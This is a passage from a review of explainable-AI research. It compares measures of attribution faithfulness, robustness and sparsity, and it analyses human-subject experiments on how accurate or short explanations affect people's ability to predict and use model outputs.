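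But an explanation should change when the model does. Subhash and colleagues describe a test that compares a heatmap explaining a trained image model with one explaining the same network after its weights are randomized. If the two heatmaps look alike, they reflect the image more than the model. A method that always marked the edges of objects might pass a robustness test but fail this one.

### How far the scores disagree

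Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case in which a different attribution scores best on each of three measures of faithfulness. The model has four on/off features and outputs 20 when all four are on. Turning off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For each attribution, sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest scores.

| Weights for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
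|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution in the top row exactly matches the effect of turning off each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But the model needs its features in combination, and the first two alone produce an output of only 1, which gives the top row the worst sufficiency. The attribution in the bottom row selects the last two features. Deleting them leaves an output of only 1, so it has the best comprehensiveness. The model is not erratic, since turning on a feature never lowers its output.

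Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures are accurate and disagree because they test different claims. "These two features matter" could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. A list of weights could be a prediction of how the output changes when the features change, or only a ranking of the features. Requiring an explanation to be accurate does not determine which claim it makes, so whoever picks a measure has to justify the choice by how people will use the explanation.

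They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a method related to SHAP that divides the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and credit applications. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the risk score by the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice would also give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use for errors.

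Measuring the effect of correcting each factor alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

Saifullah and colleagues tested whether measures also disagree outside constructed cases, using models that classify documents, label the words in them and answer questions about them. They applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight datasets, computed 17 scores, and checked whether the scores ranked the methods in the same order. Several faithfulness scores based on deleting features agreed strongly. Another correlated moderately with the rest, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and a score called monotonicity did not correlate with the others.

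Those two failures occurred because neither score could separate the methods. Monotonicity was all or nothing in this benchmark, and a little noise usually made it zero. Infidelity, which Saifullah and colleagues computed by adding noise to the inputs, was nearly identical for almost every method. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence of a deep conflict about what faithfulness means. The strong agreement also calls for caution, because scores that delete features in similar ways, with the same replacements, should be expected to agree.

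The sparsity scores did not fully agree either. Three that depend only on the weights correlated with each other at about 0.54 to 0.66, while effective complexity had little or no correlation with them. An experiment that reports an effect of "sparsity" or "faithfulness" has therefore tested one formula, and its result may not hold for others.

### Building attributions to order

Optimising for sparsity alone would produce a blank explanation, since a list of zeros has the lowest possible count. Nofshin and colleagues therefore looked for the most faithful attribution that has a given property:

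minimise faithfulness loss(*w*), subject to property loss(*w*) = 0

Requiring a loss of zero works for robustness, because one fixed list of weights for all inputs meets that requirement. For sparsity, it would again make every weight zero, so a more usable constraint is an upper limit, such as at most two non-zero weights. In practice, Nofshin and colleagues added the losses together and searched for attributions with a low total. In some cases they knew the model's formula and could write down a suitable attribution directly. In others they generated random attributions and kept the best. The explanations only had to differ enough for an experiment to compare them, so imperfect solutions were acceptable.

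Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, give each loss an adjustable weight:

minimise λ₁ × faithfulness loss + λ₂ × robustness loss + λ₃ × complexity loss + …

Each λ sets how much one property counts compared with the others. In the postcode example, suppose we may drop weights but not change them, and we minimise the squared error plus λ times the number of features shown. If λ is below 0.0025, the best explanation shows all three features. Between 0.0025 and 0.12 it shows income and savings, and between 0.12 and 0.78 it shows only income. Above 0.78, the blank explanation is best.

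We can trade faithfulness for robustness more gradually. In the ripple example, we can halve the swings in the slope, so that the attribution is 2 at *x* = 0 and 0 at *x* = 0.157. The ratio between those two points falls from about 25 to about 13. The average squared difference from the true local slope rises from 0 to 0.5, compared with 2 for the constant slope. Halving the swings therefore gives half the constant slope's gain in robustness with a quarter of its loss in faithfulness.

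Tadesse and colleagues call this control transparent, and it is more direct than adjusting the settings of existing methods. For example, they report that changing the settings of SmoothGrad, which averages local slopes over slightly altered copies of the input, can shift faithfulness and robustness in unintuitive ways. But a value of λ has no meaning by itself. It sets how squared error is weighed against the number of features, so a designer has to try several values and look at the resulting explanations.

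Robustness is also harder to optimise than sparsity, because the best attribution for one input depends on the attributions of its neighbours, which depend on those of their own neighbours. If all the inputs are known in advance, a computer can solve for all the attributions together. For inputs that arrive one at a time, Tadesse and colleagues treat the model's local slopes as noisy measurements of a smoother underlying explanation. They estimate this explanation with Gaussian process regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions to noisy data.

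They also replace the count of non-zero weights with the sum of the weights' absolute values. The sum makes the search easier because it changes gradually, whereas the count jumps whenever a weight reaches zero. This is another definition of sparsity, and it favours small weights as well as few non-zero ones.

Such methods are easiest to apply when researchers know the model's formula. When Nofshin and colleagues treated the formula as unknown, random search did not produce a varied set of explanations, because the candidates tended to be similarly faithful and robust.

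### When there is no trade-off

Sometimes one explanation is best on every property. Nofshin and colleagues give the example of a model that receives 100 features but only checks whether the first is above a threshold. An explanation that names only this feature is as sparse, faithful and robust as possible. But if a model gives a different output for every combination of the 100 values, a faithful explanation has to include all 100 features, so it cannot also be sparse.

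Between these extremes, only some of the properties conflict. Another model in the same study uses only one of two features at a time, and a third feature determines which. An explanation that names the feature in use is sparse and faithful, but it is not robust, because a slight change in the third feature can change which feature it names.

Tadesse and colleagues point out that faithfulness, robustness, low complexity and smoothness (similar weights for similar features) cannot all be maximized at once unless the model is linear. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its explanations can be both faithful and robust. But faithfulness still conflicts with sparsity, since shortening the postcode model's explanation made it less faithful even though that model is linear.

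The local slopes of a neural network are often noisy, so an explanation may change faster than the model itself. Subhash and colleagues cite work in which averaging the explanations of nearby inputs made them both more robust and more faithful. A trade-off between robustness and faithfulness begins only when no further change can improve both. Developers can also train the model to respond more smoothly, so that a faithful explanation changes less.

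The choice of models therefore affects what an experiment can find. Where the properties barely compete, explanations optimised for each will look much the same, and people will probably do about equally well with any of them. In early simulations, Nofshin and colleagues found that different properties led to different performance only when the models forced trade-offs between them, so they designed their study's models to do so.

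## The view that faithfulness matters most

Researchers who put faithfulness first see an explanation as a claim about a model, and they consider a false claim useless to someone who wants to know how the model works. Baer and colleagues summarise the usual reasoning, which is that an explanation that misrepresents the model may mislead people no matter how sparse or stable it is.

An unfaithful explanation can do more harm when it is clear. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the model mostly used the defendant's postcode. A confusing explanation would at least leave the judge aware that they don't understand the model, but a convincing one gives them a false reason to act on. Jacovi and Goldberg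 think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Unfaithful explanations can also discourage people from following good advice, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025).

An unfaithful explanation can help by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap for a text model that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, reject the odd ones and make better decisions, without learning anything about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that good decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. Because the example also means that people can make better joint decisions without faithful explanations, the case for faithfulness is strongest for tasks about the model itself, such as forward simulation and forbidden-feature tasks.

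Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation will be wrong somewhere, because it simplifies the model. They want researchers to be able to judge when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. This raises the empirical question of how much error people can tolerate.

### Heatmaps that miss by a known amount

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment in which Baer and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to heatmaps that overlapped the deciding part of a curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. In their alien-patient experiments, Nofshin and colleagues instead compared faithful attributions with explanations optimised for other properties.

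Each curve had 200 time points and contained either a 30-point peak, which made it Class A, or a 30-point valley, which made it Class B. The peak or valley could be anywhere, and the rest of the curve varied randomly with bumps of similar size, so it was hard to find without the heatmap. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to, so participants had to work out during the 20 training trials that a highlighted peak meant A and a highlighted valley meant B. At 70% overlap, the highlighted region covered 21 of the 30 deciding points and 9 irrelevant points next to them.

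The table shows how participants did in the 20 test trials, where guessing would give 50% on average.

| Overlap with the deciding region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

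Shifting the heatmap by 30% of its length removed about three quarters of the advantage over guessing, which fell from 19 points to 4.4.

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether the less faithful heatmap lowered accuracy at all, then ran the non-inferiority test with its 10-point margin. Compared with full overlap, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55%. It was also 8.1 points lower at 70% than at 85% (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 14.2). All three losses were statistically significant and could have been 10 points or more, so Baer and colleagues call them meaningful reductions.

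The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Given how widely scores varied, the observed loss had to exceed about 6.9 points to be significant, or be below about 3.1 points to rule out a true loss of 10. The study was planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which would have made a loss of 6.6 points significant.

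When overlap fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. This loss was not significant, and the second test ruled out a loss of 10 points, so the authors report no meaningful difference. However, the group with 70% overlap was only 4.4 points above guessing, so a less faithful heatmap could hardly have lowered its accuracy by 10 points unless it led people to give wrong answers systematically. The second test was therefore very likely to rule out a loss that large, and its result is little evidence that people are unaffected by heatmap errors of this size.

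### Learners and guessers

Participants who saw fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, but few of them scored near that average. Of the 51 participants, 23 scored at least 80%, and many of the others scored near 50%.

Suppose that those 23 had learned how to predict the AI and the other 28 were guessing. For the group to average 69%, the learners must have averaged about 92%:

(23 × 92% + 28 × 50%) / 51 ≈ 69%

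A mixture like this would have a standard deviation of about 23 points, close to the observed 23.7. This simple model fits the group well, though the real participants surely did not divide so neatly.

At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. If all 98 people had guessed on every question, we would expect about two to score 75% or more by luck. Guessing would give a standard deviation of 11.2 points, not much below the observed 13.1 and 12.5. About five people who had learned the rule and answered with 92% accuracy would be enough to raise the 70% group's average to 54.4%, but almost all of them would have scored above 75%. The group's small advantage over guessing probably came from people who had learned something weaker than the rule.

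Baer and colleagues conclude that less faithful heatmaps reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of making everyone slightly worse. That fits the results at the two lowest levels, but the group with 85% overlap may be different. Its average of 62.5% could come from 15 learners who were still 92% accurate, or from 23 learners whose accuracy had dropped to about 78%. The standard deviation would be about 22 points in the first case and 17 in the second. It was actually 17.9, so it seems more likely that about as many people learned the rule but made more mistakes applying it. This is only suggestive, since 51 people are too few to estimate the spread precisely.

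The split between learners and guessers also affects how to interpret a 10-point margin. The average could fall by 10 points because each person made two extra errors, which might be tolerable. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, it would also fall by that much if 12 of the 23 learners became guessers. An explanation could therefore pass a test with this margin even if nearly half of the people it used to help no longer benefited.

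### Predicting without knowing the rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders counted an answer as correct if it mentioned the local peaks or valleys. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers who saw fully correct heatmaps gave a correct answer. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern.

This does not necessarily mean that half of the high scorers failed to understand the AI. Abstract curves are hard to describe, and a person may recognise a shape without having a word for it. Some may also have learned to match the highlighted shape to a class without forming a general rule. A forward-simulation score cannot distinguish these cases, although the difference would matter if someone had to explain the AI to a colleague or predict its behaviour on an unusual curve.

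With 85% overlap, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them scored at least 80%. With full overlap, 12 of the 14 who named it scored that high. This fits the idea that the slightly shifted heatmaps let people discover the rule but made it harder to apply. At the two lowest levels of overlap, hardly anyone discovered it.

Across the four groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap and not the curve, for example by writing that the AI looked at the hot areas. Six of them had fully correct heatmaps. They had apparently not understood that the colours marked something they needed to inspect, and more faithfulness would not have solved that problem.

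Participants also rated the explanations on five statements about qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero. Within the fully correct group, ratings were related to accuracy only among people who scored at least 80%, and only weakly. Baer and colleagues treat this subgroup result as exploratory because the subgroups were small and based on the same scores they then analysed.

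One of the rating results supports the worry about convincing but false explanations. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although almost everyone in those two groups predicted the AI at about the level of guessing. Many people were misled about their own understanding. A developer who relied on such ratings would see a modest decline, even though participants had almost lost the ability to predict the AI.

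### Limits of the experiment

Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps, so their experiment cannot show whether the less faithful heatmaps did harm. People who saw only the curves might also have scored about 53%, which would mean the poor heatmaps were useless rather than harmful. To support the claim that false explanations mislead, a group without heatmaps would have to score higher, by finding some of the peaks that the heatmaps drew attention away from.

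Spillner, Ringe and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them AI predictions with "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer of those who received bogus explanations followed the AI. So plausible but unfaithful explanations do not always make people trust an AI more than they should. But participants were making a joint decision with the AI on a subject where people have their own opinions, and the study does not show what they learned about the AI from the explanations.

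The heatmaps also had only one kind of fault, apart from the small amount of noise that every group saw. Each highlighted a single region, shifted to the left or right. A real attribution method may scatter importance over the whole input, miss one of two deciding features or consistently favour sharp edges. These faults could be easier or harder to cope with than a shift.

A shifted highlight may be especially confusing for someone still looking for the rule. A highlight too far to the left of a peak mostly shows the curve rising, and one too far to the right mostly shows it falling. The reverse is true of a valley. A participant who concluded that the AI used rises and falls would find that these trends did not predict its answers. Many people did mention trends in their descriptions.

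Each participant saw the same level of overlap in training and in the test, so the experiment does not separate learning a rule from applying it. A person who already knew that the AI looked for peaks and valleys might manage well with 70% overlap, since most of the deciding region would still be highlighted. A study could check this by training everyone on correct heatmaps and then testing them on shifted ones. If this is right, a bank employee who has worked with a model for years may need less precise explanations than a new one.

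Finally, the AI was always right. There was no trained model; Baer and colleagues generated the curves and presented their true classes as the AI's answers. A heatmap that was correct about the AI was therefore also correct about the task. Real models can reach a wrong answer by using an irrelevant feature, and a faithful explanation would then show that feature. This experiment could not test whether people notice such bad reasons, which is important for overseeing AI.

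### Is there a threshold?

Baer and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% overlap. If people tolerated small errors and failed only below that threshold, developers would gain little by improving an attribution that was already above it.

The data do not show such a tolerance. It would require people to do about as well with 85% overlap as with 100%, but that comparison was inconclusive. Performance fell by similar amounts in the two steps down from full overlap, 6.6 and 8.1 points. During training, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above 50%, which it did by the seventh trial.

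A steady decline in accuracy fits the results just as well as a threshold in human understanding, and it can also explain why they flatten at the bottom. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 69.0% at full overlap to 54.4% at 70% overlap, it would be 61.7% at 85% overlap, where the observed average was 62.5%. It would reach 50% at about 61% overlap and stay there, because people who learn nothing still guess half the answers correctly. The observed accuracy at 55% overlap was 52.5%, and 50% is within its margin of error.

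The experiment gives strong evidence that a large loss of faithfulness made this AI harder to predict, but little evidence about small losses, which developers usually argue over when they compare methods. If lowering faithfulness from 100% to 85% really makes people's predictions 6.6 points worse, a study would need about 125 people in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing more levels between 70% and 100% would also help to show whether the AI becomes harder to predict gradually as faithfulness falls or only below some threshold.

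Readers also cannot apply these percentages to a score for SHAP or LIME, because an overlap of 85% is a distance along a curve, while a deletion score measures how much a model's output changes when features are removed. Baer and colleagues note that it is unclear where current methods would fall on their scale. Studies that compared ready-made heatmaps for photographs found no clear link between computed faithfulness and human performance, but the methods often differed little in faithfulness.

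### Correct explanations against plainly wrong ones

Other experiments compared correct explanations with obviously flawed ones. They measured decisions people made jointly with the AI, so a flawed explanation could lower performance by making people distrust the AI, even if it did not change their understanding of the AI. Most also used text or example images instead of attributions.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds. They used a short test to divide participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer with an explanation, which was either a description of the bird or three similar photographs. The AI identified half of the birds correctly. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI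 had named, even if the AI had named the wrong species.

With descriptions, non-experts identified 48.8% of the birds when the explanations were correct and 42.9% when they were incorrect. With photographs, they identified 49.3% and 36.7%. A person who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 50%, so the non-experts may have scored higher with correct explanations simply because they deferred to the AI more often when its explanation was consistent.

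Correct photographs made the AI's mistakes more persuasive to experts. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the species the AI had named. Morrison and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind for descriptions.

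In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) used an AI that was always right. They recruited 186 people on Prolific to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and after exclusions analysed data from 160, with 40 in each of four groups. One group had no help from the AI, and another saw only its answer. The other two groups also saw a text explanation. For one group, it described the correct style. For the other, it pointed to visible features of the building but gave reasons that belonged to another style. Participants later classified more buildings without help and described the three styles in their own words.

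| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without support | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had support, people did significantly better with correct explanations than with incorrect ones. But those with incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than those who saw only the AI's answer. The incorrect explanations may have done little harm, and much of the gap may come from the correct ones helping.

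Spitzer and colleagues' results do not establish their further conclusion that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. Without the AI, people who had seen incorrect explanations were not significantly less accurate than those who had seen correct ones or only the AI's answer. Spitzer and colleagues point out that accuracy fell sharply once the AI was removed, but it fell almost as sharply for people who had never seen an explanation. The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. They were significantly worse after incorrect explanations than after the AI's answer alone, though they reflect what people learned about architecture, not about the AI.

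*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect from a smaller study, in which 22 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles in person with help from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, but 6 of those answers came with misleading explanations. For example, it correctly discarded "flowers" from a list of words but claimed that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

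Students were less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation. A randomly chosen score from the condition with correct explanations would be higher than one from the other condition about 79% of the time. Confidence did not differ significantly, which suggests that the students did not notice the explanations were misleading. These explanations hurt the weakest students more than the strongest ones. Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory because it was small. The two conditions also used different puzzles.

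Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) address the question more directly in *Fool Me Once?* because they used real heatmaps as well as text. They showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. Explanations with many errors made people do worse when the AI was right, and accurate explanations led them to agree with the AI when it was wrong.

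Kayser and colleagues stress that factual correctness is different from faithfulness, and the difference affects what all four studies can show. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because of a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful heatmap would highlight the label, and a radiologist would rate it as a bad explanation. A heatmap that highlighted the lung would get a better rating, although it would hide the model's use of the label. The faithful heatmap could lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis, but it could also help the doctor catch a wrong one.

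These studies therefore show that people respond to whether an explanation makes sense, not that they benefit from its faithfulness. Baer and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary these two qualities separately, using an AI that sometimes follows a bad rule and explanations that sometimes reveal it.

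## The view that short explanations serve people best

One argument for short explanations is that people can attend to only a few things at once, so someone may make good use of three strong features but get lost in a list of twenty. Lage, Chen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite a 1956 estimate that working memory holds about seven items. People may use even fewer. When participants in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) described their decisions, each of the three most popular features appeared in over 30% of the descriptions, but the fourth appeared in only 16.8%.

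None of this shows how short an explanation should be. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), a paper on explanations that list the changes needed to alter an output, reports that researchers usually defend brevity by intuition. Few give a number, and those numbers range from one or two features to 30.

The rival prediction is that short explanations leave out information people need. For example, an employee checking for discrimination would not see a small weight on postcode if the explanation omitted it. *Incremental XAI* (2024) names feature reduction as the most common way to lower the mental effort of reading explanations, but warns that it limits what they can express and that oversimplifying reduces trust. If both predictions are right, the question is which effect is larger for a given task.

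### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The first experiment randomly split 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Two groups had a model with two inputs and two had a model with eight. For each model, one group saw its weights and the other saw a black box. The fifth group had no model.

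The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two-feature model predicted $1,580,000 for an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet. The eight-feature model used the same three numbers and adjusted slightly for the other six features, which gave $1,573,970. Participants saw both predictions as $1.6 million because the researchers rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment. The groups therefore differed only in how the researchers presented the model, and the two presentations were equally faithful.

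After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had preregistered three hypotheses. They expected people to predict the open two-feature model's output most accurately and to follow its predictions most closely on ordinary apartments. They also expected the groups to differ in how well participants corrected the model's large mistakes, but did not say which group would do better.

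The first three results columns are averages for the ten ordinary apartments. The last column is people's average estimate for an odd apartment that the model priced far too high, at about $1.5 million.

| Model shown | Error in predicting the model | Distance from the model's advice | Error in estimating the price | Estimate for the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, open | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
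| Eight features, open | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

The first hypothesis, about predicting the model, held. People who saw two weights made about half the error of people who saw eight. Those who saw eight did worst of all, even compared with people who saw no weights, so showing the weights helped only when there were two. Even with two weights, few people seem to have calculated the model's output, since exact arithmetic would have left almost no error.

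Contrary to the second hypothesis, people followed the open two-feature model about as closely as the eight-feature black box, and the groups were large enough to make a benefit of much more than $10,000 unlikely. Having any model made a much larger difference. People without one missed the selling price by $331,000 on average, about $100,000 more than most of the groups with a model. People would have done better to copy the model, which missed by only about $180,000.

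The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms so that the model, which added $350,000 per bathroom, would overprice it. People who saw the model's weights gave estimates about $125,000 closer to the mistaken price than people who saw a black box. This contradicts the common intuition that people catch errors more easily when they can see a model's weights.

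A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, closely repeated all three results.

### Overload, or a persuasive sum?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which a screen full of numbers may distract people from the apartment so that they miss its three bathrooms. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. People who could predict the model's output well had just written down a high price, which was still on the screen when they made their own estimate.

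The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured advice-taking in another way. Participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, then revised their estimates. Someone who started at $1.0 million, saw a prediction of $1.4 million and ended at $1.2 million had moved halfway to the prediction. People moved about as far towards the open two-feature model as towards the eight-feature black box. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the model's large mistakes as well as everyone else. Perhaps they had already looked closely at the apartments, or were anchored on their first guesses.

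The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation using only the two-feature model. Its 800 participants no longer had to predict the model's output, and half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

| Odd apartment | Model's price | Warning | Estimate with open model | Estimate with black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
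| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

People again corrected the open model less when they saw no warning. The difference was no longer significant with the warning, though the gap for the smaller apartment had only halved. The weights may have distracted people, and the warning may have brought their attention back. The results could also mean that people thought the price was reasonable because they could follow the sum, and the warning gave them a reason to doubt it.

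Neither explanation gives much support to the view that fewer features help people catch mistakes. The fourth experiment found "overload" from a display with two weights and a constant, about as short as an explanation can be. In the first experiment, people with eight-feature models corrected the mistake by about $100,000 more than people with two-feature models, and the second experiment had the same gap on its smaller scale. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features here and did not pursue it. But if the gap is real, the shorter model's mistakes were harder to correct.

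The two models differed in more than length. People shown the two-feature model could see six facts it ignored and may have thought it crude. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which makes statistical sense when the model also includes the number of bedrooms but could easily look like an error.

### Longer rules take longer to read

Lage and colleagues varied the length of explanations more finely, but their explanations were logical rules, not attributions. Participants recommended meals or medicines to aliens by reading rules such as "if the alien is coughing and tired, give antibiotics or vitamins". The researchers wrote the rules by hand and recruited 900 people for six experiments. They excluded all but 367, mostly for failing the practice questions.

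Each person chose a recommendation that followed from the rules (forward simulation), checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules (verification), and judged whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed (counterfactual simulation). The table shows how much longer correct answers took as the explanations became more complex, calculated from the estimated effects in the meal and medicine versions.

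| Change in the explanation | Extra time |
|---|---|
| From 2 rules to 10 | 8 to 9 seconds |
| From 2 options in each rule's answer to 5 | 5 to 7 seconds |
| From 1 new concept to 5 | about 24 seconds |
| From 2 appearances of each condition to 5 | 3 to 6 seconds |

After a strict correction for the number of tests, only the effect of new concepts was significant in both versions. The effects of length were significant in one version, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when the rules named it and defined it separately, even though the separate definition made the rules look tidier.

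None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the research, found small drops in accuracy as explanations grew longer. The later experiments may have found no significant effect because their instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants could spend more time on long explanations instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when participants had to hurry.

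The type of question affected people's performance more than the length of the explanation did. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to attributions, and Lage and colleagues themselves ask whether it extends to numerical models. A longer attribution probably takes longer to read, and an unfamiliar feature, such as a ratio the bank has invented, probably takes more effort than another familiar one. The exact times will not carry over. Someone reading rules can skip those that don't apply, whereas every bar in an attribution counts towards the total. In that respect bars resemble the new concepts, all of which participants needed to reach the answer. But a reader who wants only a rough answer can ignore the small bars, and rules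 have no equivalent shortcut.

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) also suggests caution about this view. It compared rules with weights by having 340 people predict a model's output from six attributes. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the attributes' effects were fairly linear, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not. People found rules, but not weights, harder to recall than to read, so two explanations of the same length can place different demands on memory.

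### Experiments on mental effort

More recent studies often measure cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires, usually by asking people to rate how demanding or frustrating the task was. Few of these studies vary only the number of features.

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays. A short list of weights took the least effort to read but described the predictions least accurately. A full set of curves, one for each feature, was the most accurate but took the most effort. The paper's own method simplified some of the curves, which reduced the effort without losing accuracy. A count of features would not reflect this improvement, because a curve with many bends is harder to read than a straight line for the same feature.

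*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer care and warns that overly complex ones can demand more mental effort. It also cites earlier research that found no significant difference in cognitive load between people with explanations and people with only the AI. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used software that suggests which settings to try next, and mental demand fell when they received explanations in any of three formats. When the explanations were rules, it fell from 64 to 59 on a 100-point scale. They had first done the task without explanations, so practice may account for part of the drop.

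Using fewer words or features may not make an explanation easier. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied 288 people making loan decisions. Counterfactual explanations reduced cognitive load, even though participants found them less understandable. Attributions did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of AI help did. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) compared six explanations that differed partly in how selective they were. People's preferences depended on who they were and what the explanation was for.

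How little effort an explanation takes to read is also a poor measure of how well people understand it, because an explanation can be easy to read when it leaves out the difficult part. In the experiments in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), people understood explanations less well the more simplification distorted them.

### Three things called sparsity

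Researchers call an explanation sparse in at least three situations. The model may have few inputs. An attribution method may keep only the strongest features of a larger model and give the rest a weight of zero. Or the software may compute a full attribution but hide most of it, perhaps behind a "show more" button.

All three can show the user the same picture. In the loan example, it might be the two bars for debt and missed payments, which give the applicant a score of 42.

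| What is sparse | Model's actual score | Score from the visible bars |
|---|---|---|
| A model that uses only debt and missed payments, with the same weights and average score | 42 | 42 |
| An attribution cut to its top two features | 49 | 42 |
| A display that hides the other two features | 49 | 42, or 49 after opening the full list |

Only the model with few inputs becomes simpler to explain without losing faithfulness, but it may make worse predictions about who will repay. The bank could also fix the shortened display by adding a third bar, "everything else: +7", so that people could predict the score exactly.

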